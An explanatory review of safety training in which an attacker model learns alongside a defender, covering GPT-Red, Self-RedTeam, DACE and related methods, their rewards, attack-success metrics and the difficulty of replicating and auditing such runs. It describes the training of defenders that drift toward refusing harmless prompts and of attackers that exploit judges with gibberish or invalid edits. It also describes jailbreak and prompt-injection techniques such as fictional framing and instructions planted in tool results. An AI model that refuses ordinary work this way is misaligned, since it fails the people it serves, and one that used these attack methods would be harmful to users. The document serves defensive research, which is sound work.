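# Replicating, comparing and auditing safety training in which the adversary learns alongside the model

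## How an adversary that learns alongside the model produces its training data

In safety training, developers teach a language model to refuse harmful requests and ignore hostile instructions. They usually use a dataset of prompts that people or programs wrote beforehand. Since 2025, several research groups, and OpenAI at production scale, have replaced part of that dataset with a second model, the attacker, which writes prompts or planted text that make the first model, the defender, misbehave. The defender learns to resist these attacks while still doing its ordinary work, and the attacker adapts in response. This method is co-training. Many authors call it self-play, though that name fits best when one model takes both roles.

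Most of the attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a request worded so that the model gives help it would normally refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider places in something the model will read during a task, such as a web page, an email or a file, so that the model obeys it as if its user had written it.

Developers train the adversary alongside the model because a fixed set of attacks has limits. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which extends co-training to models that carry out tasks with tools, notes that such a set stays the same while the defender improves. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) add in *DACE* that it can harden a defender only against attacks that someone has already collected. But co-training makes the work harder to check, because the recipe (the code, starting models, starting prompts, judge and settings) exists before training begins, while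 the attacks are produced only during a particular run, meaning one execution of that recipe from start to finish.

### Reward, judge and attack success rate

Co-training relies on reinforcement learning. In the older supervised method, as *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) explains, training makes a model more likely to produce fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a grader gives each one a numerical score called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to produce high-reward outputs more often. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore generates responses during training, and co-training generates the prompts as well.

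*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) describes the training loop for the simple case in which only the attacker learns. The attacker writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a classifier estimates the probability that the answer is harmful. The classifier is the judge, the model or program that decides whether a response is unsafe. The program uses the estimated probability as the reward to update the attacker, then repeats the loop. In co-training, the program also updates the target, using a reward that is roughly the reverse of the attacker's.

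The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that the judge counts as having worked, but researchers calculate it differently. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts the share of harmful objectives for which the target gives a harmful response. In one experiment, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) counts a test case as broken if at least one attack on it succeeds. OpenAI's public announcement of the same system, also titled *GPT-Red* (2026), gives an average over all attempts in one of its charts. If every attempt independently has a one in ten chance of success and the attacker gets ten attempts per case, the same defender would have an ASR of 10% averaged over attempts, but about 65% when measured as the share of cases with at least one success.

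### One iteration of GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker it had trained against a group of defenders. Wallace and colleagues describe the training loop step by step. The attacker and defenders all start as strong models that reason in text before answering.

At the start of each iteration, the program draws an environment, which consists of a conversation and a set of files, and one defender from the group. Most environments are ordinary training tasks that OpenAI converted, which involve browsing, handling email, calling a developer's functions or writing code. For example, the defender might have to make slides from some market reports in a folder.

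Next the program chooses where the attack will go, typically in the result of a tool call, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data. The attacker can change a single tool response or a few unprivileged files. In the example, it might control one of the market reports. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original content it can overwrite, but little else about the task.

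The attacker then drafts some text and submits it through a tool. The program puts the draft in place, runs the defender, and returns the result, sometimes with the probabilities that the defender assigned to its own words and with feedback from judge models. The attacker revises and tries again until it submits a final version or runs out of time. Much of the method's strength comes from this repeated revision. With an untrained attacker, Wallace and colleagues found that attempts that built on earlier results broke more cases than the same number of independent attempts. The program discards all the intermediate calls to the defender and keeps only the end point of the search, which was run against one version of one defender.

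Programs and language models then check whether the attack follows the rules, for instance whether it has the format of a real tool response. An invalid attack receives zero reward. Without this check, the attacker could get reward by altering things that no real outsider could reach.

The program now inserts the final attack and resumes the defender from that point. A language model's output is partly random, so an attack that worked during probing can fail here.

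The attacker and defender are then scored, and their rewards are usually not exact opposites. The attacker is rewarded if its attack was valid and achieved its goal. The defender must both ignore the planted instruction and finish the original task. If it ignores the instruction but never makes the slides, it has not met its goal, even though the attack also failed. For jailbreaks, the rewards are closer to opposites. A rubric measures how close the response comes to a maximally harmful answer, and training pushes the attacker to raise that score and the defender to lower it.

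Finally, the program updates both the attacker and the defender. Both are slightly different in the next iteration, so drawing the same environment again would tend to produce a different attack.

The attacker trains against a group of defenders because, in early experiments with a single defender, it often settled on one narrow class of attack. Against many defenders with different strengths, the attacker does better by looking for each one's weakness. Wallace and colleagues describe the defenders as learning at the same time as the attacker, but they also list the defenders in the final run as a suite of past models, up to and including GPT-5.5. Their account does not make clear which of these were still learning, which matters to anyone who wants to repeat the run.

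Most outsiders cannot train at this scale. OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much compute on it as on the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest published safety run of its kind.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal. After training it, OpenAI used it to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, which is available to the public. The team measured how often each attack succeeded over repeated trials, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. GPT-5.6 therefore learned from the output of an attacker that had trained against other defenders. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the chat itself, succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol 0.05% of the time. The attacker, the defender and the test all belong to OpenAI.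 Its accounts also differ on which model first involved GPT-Red's precursors, with GPT-5.3 given in the announcement and GPT-5.2 in the technical paper.

### Other arrangements of attacker and defender

The arrangement that needs the fewest resources uses one model for both roles. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built Self-RedTeam this way in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. The model receives a harmful or harmless starting prompt and an instruction to act as attacker, reasons in private, and rewrites the prompt. The same model, now instructed to act as defender, sees only the rewritten prompt and responds. A classifier called WildGuard then labels whether the rewritten prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal. The defender is rewarded when its response is harmless, and rewarded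 further when it refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one. The attacker receives the exact opposite of the defender's reward, plus a bonus for keeping the intent of the starting prompt. The harmless starting prompts are essential because without them a defender could score perfectly by refusing everything. The attacker makes these prompts look dangerous and wins if the defender refuses.

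Written as mathematics, the core of the game is

min_A max_D E[r(a, d)],

where a is the attack, d the response, and r the judge's score. The attacker A pushes the expected score down and the defender D pushes it up. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither side can gain by changing alone, the defender's response to any prompt scores at least zero, which counts as safe. The idea is short. A plain refusal scores zero, so the defender never has to accept less on average, and if some prompt did push it lower, the attacker would switch to that prompt. But "safe" here means safe according to the judge, and the theorem says nothing about a run that stops short of equilibrium. The authors themselves call reaching an exact equilibrium challenging in practice.

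*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) also uses a single model. A judge gives each response a score s from 1 (safe) to 5 (a complete failure). The attacker's reward is (s − 1)/4 and the defender's is (5 − s)/4, so the two always add up to one. The system, Safety Self-Play, also stores cases in which either role did badly and mixes them into later batches, so the training data at a given step depends on the run's past as well as on the model's current state.

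Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against sharing weights between attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right instruction is unsafe as a defender. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, object that the two goals pull the shared weights in opposite directions. This conflict need not prevent the defender from improving. Liu and colleagues normalise the rewards separately for each role, and their three Qwen models, of 3 to 14 billion parameters, improved on all nine measures of refusing harmful requests. Those measures test the model only as a defender, however, so they do little to answer the first objection.

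The alternative is to use two separate models, where the main choice is when each one learns. MAGIC freezes the attacker while the defender learns, then freezes the defender while the attacker learns. AdvGame, from Paulus and colleagues, trains both at once. Its judge picks the better of two responses because language models are poor at giving absolute scores. The attacker's reward is deliberately not the negative of the defender's, because if it were, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish. AdvGRPO, from Bullwinkel and colleagues, first trains the attacker alone so that the defender does not dominate from the start, then alternates between the two, switching after a fixed number of steps.

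Two-model recipes also need an attacker model that doesn't refuse to write attacks. Wen and colleagues found that an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to rewrite harmful prompts, so they first train it on examples of attacks. For their Llama experiments, Paulus and colleagues started from a version with its refusals removed. A team replicating either method must also obtain the starting attacker. DACE builds on MAGIC and adds an archive of past attacks to counter strategy collapse, in which the attacker narrows its repertoire, and forgetting, in which the defender loses earlier resistance.

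Yun and colleagues train in rounds. In each round, the attacker learns against a fixed target. They then train the target to refuse the attacks found so far, reset the attacker to its original weights and start the next round. They keep the collected prompts and train the final target on all of them. Of all these methods, this one produces the closest thing to an ordinary dataset.

| System | What learns, and when | Judge during training | Starting material |
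|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues | One model, both roles together | WildGuard | 26,000 prompts, half of them harmless |
| Safety Self-Play, Wang and colleagues | One model, both roles together | Language model, scores 1 to 5 | 5,000 harmful goals |
| MAGIC, Wen and colleagues | Two models in alternation | Qwen3Guard | 30,000 prompts, half of them harmless |
| AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues | Two models at once | Language model, compares pairs | Harmful and harmless prompts |
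| AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues | Two models in alternation, attacker first alone | GPT-4.1 | Harmful objectives and harmless prompts |
| GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues | One attacker, a group of defenders | Programs and language models | Converted training tasks |
| Active Attacks, Yun and colleagues | Attacker throughout, target at intervals | Llama Guard 2 | None; the attacker writes freely |

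### The contrast with a fixed dataset

Anyone can download a published dataset, count its entries, read a sample and search it for errors before training on it. Two teams that use the same file know that they share their data. In co-training, the file that exists beforehand is only raw material. Self-RedTeam, for example, takes its 26,000 starting prompts from a public collection, but the defender receives them only after the attacker has rewritten them, and the rewriting changes as the attacker learns.

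IH-Challenge falls between a fixed dataset and an adversary that learns. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI released a set of task skeletons, each with a trusted instruction, an empty slot for the attack, and a small program that grades the response. The skeletons and graders can be inspected like any dataset, but an attacker model filled the slots during training by probing the current defender. The attacker did not learn, but its attacks grew harder over training because it worked from the feedback of an improving defender. Because the attacks depend on the defender's responses, two teams could start from the same download, train different defenders, and end up having trained on different attacks, even with an attacker that doesn't learn.

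Liu and colleagues made a fairly direct comparison of self-play and training on fixed attacks, using Qwen2.5-14B, a model of 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy each way and gave both the same additional conversational training. On adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, ASR was 74.2% before training, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play. On adversarial prompts from HarmBench, another standard test, ASR was 8.4% after training on fixed attacks and 6.4% after self-play. On a third set of jailbreaks there was practically no difference (10.4% and 10.6%). The advantage of self-play looks real but uneven. Without the conversational training, self-play took 44 to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks. That is a modest increase for a developer, and it explains why laboratories accept training data that nobody can inspect in advance.

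### Replicating, comparing and auditing

Three jobs become harder when the data come into being this way.

Replicating a result means repeating the procedure and checking whether it produces the reported result. With a fixed dataset, both runs start from the same prompts. When the adversary learns alongside the model, a second run will normally generate different prompts, so replication should not be judged by whether the two sets of attacks match. It succeeds if the attack success rate (ASR) against the new defender, and the defender's performance on ordinary work, fall within a range that the replicating team set in advance based on known variation between runs.

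Comparing two methods means deciding which one produces the more robust defender. Each defender has trained against its own attacker, so a low attack success rate (ASR) against that attacker may only mean that the attacker is weak. The ranking should therefore hold on attacks that neither defender trained on, with the same judge and the same way of calculating ASR. The gap between the methods also has to be larger than the gap between two runs of one method, and the better score must not come from refusing more often.

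An auditor judges from outside whether a reported result holds, usually without being able to repeat the run. The auditor works from the training log, which contains the generated attacks, the responses, the judge's verdicts, and checkpoints (saved copies of the models at different stages). An audit succeeds when the auditor can trace a published number back to the individual verdicts behind it, has reason to believe nothing is missing, and can say whether the claim holds. The claim may well fail, and the audit still succeeds if it shows that. To audit GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05%, the auditor would need to know which attacks were counted, how many attempts each one got, what the judge treated as a failure, and whether GPT-5.6 had trained on anything close to those attacks.

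## Why two runs of the same recipe produce different data

Chance affects every training run. With a fixed dataset, an early random difference changes the model but not the examples it trains on next. When the adversary learns alongside the model, that difference also changes the next batch of examples, which then changes both models again.

### Where chance enters

The obvious source of differences is the seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues' AdvGRPO draws the objectives for each step at random from a pool. A different seed changes the order in which the attacker receives them, so it might start with an easy objective instead of a hard one.

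Sampling text adds far more random choices. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens. At 0 it always picks the most likely token, and at 1.0 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. AdvGRPO and DACE both generate their training text at 1.0, because reinforcement learning needs varied attempts to compare. In Yu and colleagues' setup for DACE, each defender step uses 96 attacks and samples four responses to each, for a total of 384 responses, and the schedule has ten rounds of 15 such steps. Reusing the seed would in principle repeat all these choices, but only if everything else is identical, including the order in which the processors add numbers.

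DACE also chooses partly at random which old attacks to show the defender again. For each attack in its archive, the program counts recent successes s and failures f, then draws a random number from a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution. The number lies between 0 and 1 and tends to be higher when successes outnumber failures. The 32 attacks with the highest numbers go into the defender's next batch, so two runs with identical archives would still replay different attacks. The archives will also soon differ, because an attack enters only after it has succeeded, and one chance refusal can keep it out.

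The order of updates also matters. DACE's attacker trains for 15 steps against a frozen defender before the roles switch. If the attacker finds an effective style at the first step, it has 14 more steps to reinforce that style before the defender can respond, but it has none if it finds the style at the last step.

Some recipes depend on models that the team doesn't control. AdvGRPO uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as its judge, and also as the target on which the attacker trains before co-training begins. Yu and colleagues had Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro write about 40,000 examples that teach DACE's attacker how to format its attacks. If a company changes or withdraws a model that outsiders can reach only through its interface, nobody can run the recipe as written. A team can save and share the 40,000 examples, but a judge has to score new attacks during each run, so a judge with downloadable weights,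 such as WildGuard or Qwen3Guard, is much safer for replication. When Yu and colleagues trained with WildGuard in place of Qwen3Guard, the ASR on adversarial WildJailbreak prompts was about the same (7.4% against 6.8%), but the defender answered 95.2% of harmless prompts that look like attacks, down from 99.4%. With only one run per judge, this is weak evidence of what a silent change of judge might do.

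### How a single update enlarges a difference

AdvGRPO and DACE both use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The attacker writes several attacks from one starting prompt, and the program compares each reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to produce that text again, and a negative one makes it less likely. AdvGRPO uses groups of eight for single prompts. Suppose for simplicity that a successful attack earns 1 and a failed one earns 0. If all eight attacks fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. If one succeeds because the defender happened to sample a bad response, that attack gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the other seven get about −0.4 each, so a single random response is enough to push the attacker strongly towards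 one style of attack when it would otherwise have had no update.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify noise in the judge's scores. Suppose a judge with a graded scale gives eight nearly identical attacks scores that differ by a hundredth. The division rescales those small differences to the same spread as large ones, so noise in the judge can affect the attacker's training as much as a real difference in quality. Real systems combine several rewards and apply further corrections, which changes the numbers but doesn't remove this effect.

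After an update that favours one style of attack, the attacker writes more attacks in that style, and the defender gets more practice against them. The defender's remaining weaknesses now differ from those in the other team's run, so the same attack would earn a different reward in each. Whether the two runs keep diverging depends on how further training affects a style that has become common.

### An illustration with two urns

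A Pólya urn can serve as an illustration, though not as a model of any real training run. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball, which stand for two styles of attack. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another ball of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely on the next draw.

After n draws, the number of red draws is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n. Any particular sequence with k red draws has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability of k red draws is 1/(n + 1) for every k. After 100 draws, red is as likely to make up almost none of the urn, or almost all of it, as about half. In about one run in five, one colour ends up with more than 90% of the balls. Both colours start with identical chances, and the first few draws largely determine the final shares.

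If each draw instead adds a ball of the colour that wasn't drawn, the urn is called a Friedman urn. The more common colour is drawn more often, which adds more balls of the other colour, so red's share settles at one half. After 100 draws, the standard deviation of red's share between runs is about 3 percentage points, compared with 29 for the Pólya urn.

The attacker's reward acts like the first rule, because a style that works becomes more frequent and so has more opportunities to earn reward. The defender's adaptation acts like the second, because the defender gets more practice against frequent styles, so other styles then earn more reward. Co-training contains both effects, and the outcome depends on their relative strength and the length of the run. If each draw adds nine balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, each colour's share still tends to one half. But after 300 draws,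 the colour drawn first still makes up about 62% of the urn on average. Similarly, a weak correcting effect may be too slow to balance the styles in a run of a few hundred steps.

Self-RedTeam provides evidence for both forces. Liu and colleagues trained one attacker against a fixed defender, which removes the correcting force, and used GPT-4o to sort its attacks into 35 known tactics. A single tactic accounted for 86.3% of the attacks. In self-play, where the defender adapts, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the effective number of tactics was 4.6, compared with 1.9 against the fixed defender.

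Adversarial training differs from the urn in several ways. The urn's colours start out equal, but some styles of attack work better than others from the beginning, so separate runs may well narrow to the same one. The attacker can also come up with a new style, which would be like adding a third colour to an urn that never gains one. A defender that learns to resist one style may become better at resisting similar styles too. Finally, a Friedman urn settles down, while an attacker and defender can repeat a cycle in which the defender learns to resist one style, the attacker moves to another, the defender loses its resistance to the first, and the attacker returns to it.

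### Measuring collapse and forgetting

Yu and colleagues give formal definitions of the two failures that DACE addresses. They divide attacks into a grid of 12 categories of harm by 10 styles, which makes 120 cells. If p_b is the share of the attacker's output that falls in cell b, then the entropy

H(p) = −Σ p_b log p_b

measures how evenly the attacks are spread. Dividing by log 120, the largest possible value, gives 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 when every attack falls in one cell. Strategy collapse occurs when this normalised entropy is below a threshold between 0 and 1, with most attacks in a few dominant cells. Anyone who applies the definition has to choose the threshold. For scale, an attacker that used 12 cells equally and ignored the other 108 would score 0.52.

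When Yu and colleagues removed DACE's reward for diversity, the attacker's successful attacks showed little variety. Their entropy in the archive was 2.54 at step 100 and 2.49 at step 300, or 0.52 after normalisation, and only about 35% of the archive's cells were occupied. With the reward in place, normalised entropy reached 0.90 and every cell was occupied. These are single runs, and the one without the reward already lacked variety by step 100, so the measurements are better evidence of a persistent lack of variety than of a decline.

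The diversity reward works much like the second urn. The program calculates how much a new attack raises the entropy of the archive and divides that by the largest rise any single attack could have caused then. An attack in the emptiest cell gets the full bonus of 1, and an attack in a crowded cell gets nothing. If the attack fails against the defender, the program halves the bonus. The diversity reward should make the mix of styles more similar from run to run, even though the wording still differs. DACE's safety scores did vary less across three seeds than MAGIC's.

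MAGIC itself is a harder case for the definition of collapse. Yu and colleagues used a classifier to sort its attacks from the last 15 training steps into the same grid. The attacks covered 45.8% of the cells, compared with 88.3% for DACE, but the entropies were nearly equal at 3.38 and 3.46 (0.71 and 0.72 after normalisation). DACE's attacker visited many more cells, most of them rarely. No sensible entropy threshold would classify one attacker as collapsed and the other as healthy, so anyone comparing runs should report both coverage and entropy.

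Better evidence that something went wrong in MAGIC comes from testing its attacker on four defenders it had not encountered in training. Its average ASR fell from 43.9% at step 150 to 14.3% at step 300, well below the 33.5% of an untrained attacker. Over the same period, the average for DACE's attacker rose from 63.5% to 67.7%. These results also come from one run of each, but they suggest that data quality can differ greatly between the first and second halves of a run.

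The second definition concerns the defender. Take the attacks that succeeded at an earlier step t₀ and replay them against the defender at a later step t. Forgetting is the average change in their success rates,

F(t₀, t) = E[ASR_t(x) − ASR_t₀(x)],

and it counts as a failure when it exceeds a chosen tolerance. To measure it, Yu and colleagues took 4,000 attacks archived around step 100 and replayed them against the final defender of the same run. In full DACE, 7.3% succeeded. In a run without the replay of old attacks, 24.5% did. For attacks from around step 300 the figures were much closer, at 8.1% and 12.8%, so without replay it was mainly the older attacks that still worked.

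Forgetting would produce that pattern, but these figures are success rates at the end of training, and forgetting is defined as a rise in success rate. A defender that never learned to resist the early attacks would also do badly on them. The definition can miss forgetting too, because it measures the change from a point when the attacks had just succeeded. Suppose some attacks work 80% of the time at step 100, 5% at step 150 after the defender has trained on them, and 40% at step 300. The defender has lost resistance since step 150, yet F(100, 300) is −40 points, which counts as no forgetting. Testing the same attacks at intermediate checkpoints and comparing the final ASR with the lowest one reached would detect this loss.

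Yu and colleagues also say that the two failures reinforce each other, since a narrow attacker trains a narrow defender, which in turn leads the attacker back to the same kinds of attack. Their experiments give this only modest support. Without the diversity reward, coverage stayed near 35%, but the success rate of replayed attacks rose only a little, to between 9% and 12%. Without replay, coverage still reached 99%. Each failure can evidently occur largely without the other. However, the comparison is slightly uneven because each run replayed its own attacks, and a narrow collection is presumably easier to keep resisting.

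### Adding randomness did not restore variety

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AdvGRPO's attackers narrowed to a few framings, so they tried two ways of making the attackers' word choices more random. They trained three 14-billion-parameter attackers for 200 steps each against a fixed target, GPT-4.1. The first used neither method. The second received a bonus for less predictable wording in the first five tokens of each attack, where the approach is usually set. The third used on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), which rescales each token's contribution to the update so that overall randomness stays constant.

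| Attacker | Final token entropy | ASR | Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | Difference in meaning (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.02 | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Bonus for unpredictable wording | 1.60 | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OPEFO | 1.17 | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The bonus made the wording more varied but lowered the attack success rate by about ten points. It was also hard to tune, since raising its maximum strength from 0.10 to 0.15 made the attacker incoherent. OPEFO was stable but changed almost nothing. Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks and found that the first and third attackers nearly always presented the request as fiction. The second used a wider range of settings, but still put every request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario.

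Their explanation is that GRPO rewards whichever framing works reliably and gives the attacker no incentive to look for another. Token-level randomness only rewords the same idea. DACE's bonus rewards a change of category or style, which is the level at which the narrowing occurs.

Two of these attackers narrowed to the same framing, so a collapsed run may be easier to replicate than a healthy one. If two logs agree closely, both attackers may have explored well, or both may have got stuck on the same framing.

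Bullwinkel and colleagues measured all this against a fixed target, not a defender that adapts. They suspect that the same narrowness carries over to co-training and explains why their defender remained weak against DAN, a separate collection of jailbreaks, with an ASR of 24 to 26%. They also stop training soon after the attacker's reward levels off, because they expect further steps to fit the defender to a narrow range of attacks.

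### One game with many equilibria

Two runs that take different routes may also end with different defenders. Self-RedTeam's theorem describes the end point of training as a Nash equilibrium at which every response is safe, but La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) show in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that the game has many such equilibria, including some with defenders nobody would want.

As in the theorem, a refusal always scores zero. An unsafe response scores −1, and any other safe response scores zero or more. Suppose the attacker sends only malicious prompts, for which no response can score above zero, and the defender refuses them all. This is an equilibrium, because the attacker cannot lower the score of a refusal by changing its prompts and the defender cannot raise its score by answering.

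Now suppose the defender is ideal, meaning it responds safely to malicious prompts and gives the most helpful safe answer to everything else. Any harmless prompt would give the defender a positive score, so the attacker's best choice is again to send only malicious prompts, which makes this an equilibrium too.

La Malfa and colleagues also show that small changes in the attacker have limited effect. If V is the expected score, then for any two attackers A and A′ facing the same defender D,

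|V(A, D) − V(A′, D)| ≤ 2 · TV(A, A′),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one attacker's mix of prompts into the other's. An attacker that shifts 1% of its probability to new prompts changes the expected score by at most 0.02. A defender that always refuses would therefore have little to gain from answering even if the attacker occasionally sent something harmless.

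The defender scores zero at both equilibria, because a two-player game with exactly opposed rewards has the same value at every equilibrium. Describing the two equilibria as the lower and upper extremes of the defender's payoff therefore cannot be right for the equilibrium score itself. The two defenders differ only on prompts that the attacker no longer sends. This makes the problem worse for anyone replicating a run, because the reward curve doesn't show which defender the training has produced. Finding out requires testing the defender on harmless prompts from outside the game.

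This is consistent with the theorem, because Liu and colleagues prove only that the defender is safe, and a defender that always refuses is safe. But the reward they use in training differs from the one in the proof. It combines h, the reward for a harmless response, with q, the reward for correctly choosing whether to refuse or answer. When the prompt is harmless, a refusal earns the defender h − q and a harmless answer earns h + q. If the defender refuses everything, an attacker with a harmless starting prompt does best by keeping it harmless, and the defender then does best by answering. Always refusing is therefore not an equilibrium of Self-RedTeam's training game.

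Like the objection, the theorem applies to a simpler game than the one the models play, so it does not carry over directly. Its proof relies on the attacker switching to any prompt that produces an unsafe response, but in training the attacker may not switch if it would lose the bonus for keeping the original intent.

A run can drift towards constant refusal even when the reward rules it out at equilibrium. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B without the private reasoning step, it answered 52.8% of harmless prompts that resemble attacks. With the full method, which includes that step and extra conversational training, it answered 93.6%. Both versions used the same rewards for harm and refusal.

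### When attacker and defender share weights

La Malfa and colleagues make a second argument, which applies only when one model plays both roles. It concerns gradients, the directions in which small changes to the weights most increase an objective. The defender's objective is the expected score E[r], and the attacker's is E[−r]. With a for the attack and d for the response, they write the combined update as

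E[r · (∇ log π(d | a) − ∇ log π(a))].

The first term changes the probability of the response and the second changes the probability of the attack. When the defender resists (r is positive), the update makes the response more likely and the attack less likely, so the model moves away from prompts it already handles. When the attack succeeds (r is negative), the update makes the attack more likely and the response less likely. Both changes act on the same weights, and La Malfa and colleagues expect them to interfere, leaving a mediocre attacker that puts little pressure on the defender, an outcome they call self-consistency. They add that if the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that improves the defender also improves the attacker.

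As they define the objectives, that last case is impossible. The attacker's objective is exactly minus the defender's, so the full gradients always point in opposite directions and both objectives can't rise together. The argument needs a distinction between the full gradients and the updates used in training, which credit each role only for its own text. Call those updates g_A for the attacker and g_D for the defender. A small defender step of size η then changes the attacker's objective by approximately

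η(g_A · g_D − |g_D|²).

With separate models, only the second term remains, and the attacker's objective falls. Sharing weights adds the first term, which may be positive or negative. Sharing therefore couples the roles, but we cannot conclude from the algebra alone that sharing weakens the attacker.

Self-RedTeam also departs from the simplified argument in two ways that could reduce the interference. It gives the two roles separate instructions, so the same weights can produce quite different behaviour in each. It also normalises their rewards separately, so the sign of the raw score no longer determines whether an update encourages or discourages a text.

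The experimental results are in the direction La Malfa and colleagues predict. They froze the base model and trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, for each role. They then had attackers from both methods rewrite 100 harmful requests and tested the rewrites on the same untrained model, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The Self-RedTeam attackers succeeded 18% of the time at 3 billion parameters and 9% at 7 billion, while the attackers with separate adapters reached 35% and 24%. Separate adapters also introduced a new problem, in which some training runs broke down and produced strings of exclamation marks. Self-RedTeam trains all the model's weights while the alternative trains only the adapters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the roles. Training a single adapter for both roles would show how much of the gain comes from that separation.

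## Three ways to repeat a run

A team can repeat a co-training run in three ways. In an exact replay, the team reproduces every generated prompt and weight update to test whether the reported computation took place. In retraining on the log, it trains a new defender on the attacks recorded in the earlier run, with no live attacker, to test whether those attacks are enough to produce a robust defender. In a fresh rerun, it executes the recipe again with a new attacker that generates new data, to test whether the recipe works more than once.

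### What an exact replay needs

To replay a run exactly, a team has to keep everything that can affect any number in it, including the recipe, the seeds, the version of every program, the type and number of processors, and how the work was divided among them. The team can also start from a checkpoint partway through and repeat only a short stretch. The checkpoint then has to include the optimizer state carried over from earlier updates, the state of the random number generator, and any stored attacks, such as DACE's archive.

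An exact replay doesn't need to call the judge again, so a team can attempt one even if the judge is available only through a company's interface and the company may have changed it. In a successful replay the judge would see the same texts in the same order, so the team can use the recorded verdicts. If the replay produces a text with no recorded verdict, it has already diverged from the original run.

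### Why fixed seeds are not enough

Reusing a seed repeats the random choices, but the arithmetic can still differ. Computers store a language model's numbers with limited precision, so sums get rounded, and the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a large model performs billions of additions for every token.

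In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the order varies in text generation mainly because of batching. A program that serves a model processes several requests together, and the size of the group depends on how many are waiting. The graphics processor (GPU) splits up its sums differently for small and large groups, so a response can depend on how many other requests arrived with it. Many people had assumed that the order varies because GPU cores finish at unpredictable times, but repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

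To measure the effect, the lab gave Qwen3-235B the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, with no random sampling. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The lab then replaced the relevant GPU programs, called kernels, with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

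Batch sizes can vary often during co-training. GPT-Red's attackers draft text, query a defender and revise, so requests presumably reach the defender whenever an attacker finishes a draft.

Tiny differences also grow quickly, so a replay that is almost exact at one step will not stay almost exact. In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) processed the same responses twice with the same program and settings. The probabilities assigned to each token differed between the two runs by 95 to 97% as much as they did between a program for generating text and a program for training. The team also built a system that gives identical results every time. To test the smallest possible disturbance in that system, they changed one number in the model's input by a single rounding unit. On the tokens that followed, the differences reached 69 to 91% of the usual level.

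Software that gives identical results on one machine may give different results on another, because a different GPU or software version can round differently. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to its training software, treats bitwise determinism and seeded reproducibility as separate goals. It says that seeded reproducibility adds little overhead and gives the same trajectory on the same hardware and software. Given what Zhu and colleagues measured, "the same trajectory" probably means only a similar one unless the software is also deterministic.

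### What deterministic software offers and costs

Thinking Machines Lab timed its kernels on 1,000 short responses from an 8-billion-parameter model. Standard software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and an improved version took 42. The improved version took 61.5% more time than the standard software, so its throughput was about 38% lower. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) overstates this loss by reporting the 61.5% as the drop in throughput. Its broader argument, that exact reproducibility is an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit, fits the progress since then.

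Later in September 2025, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* described how SGLang's developers had built these kernels into their open-source program for running language models. The average slowdown fell to about 34%. The developers also made sampling repeatable at temperatures above 0, which reinforcement learning needs, by deriving each random choice from the input and the request's seed. With the developers of slime, a reinforcement learning framework, they ran GRPO twice on Qwen3-8B and got identical training curves.

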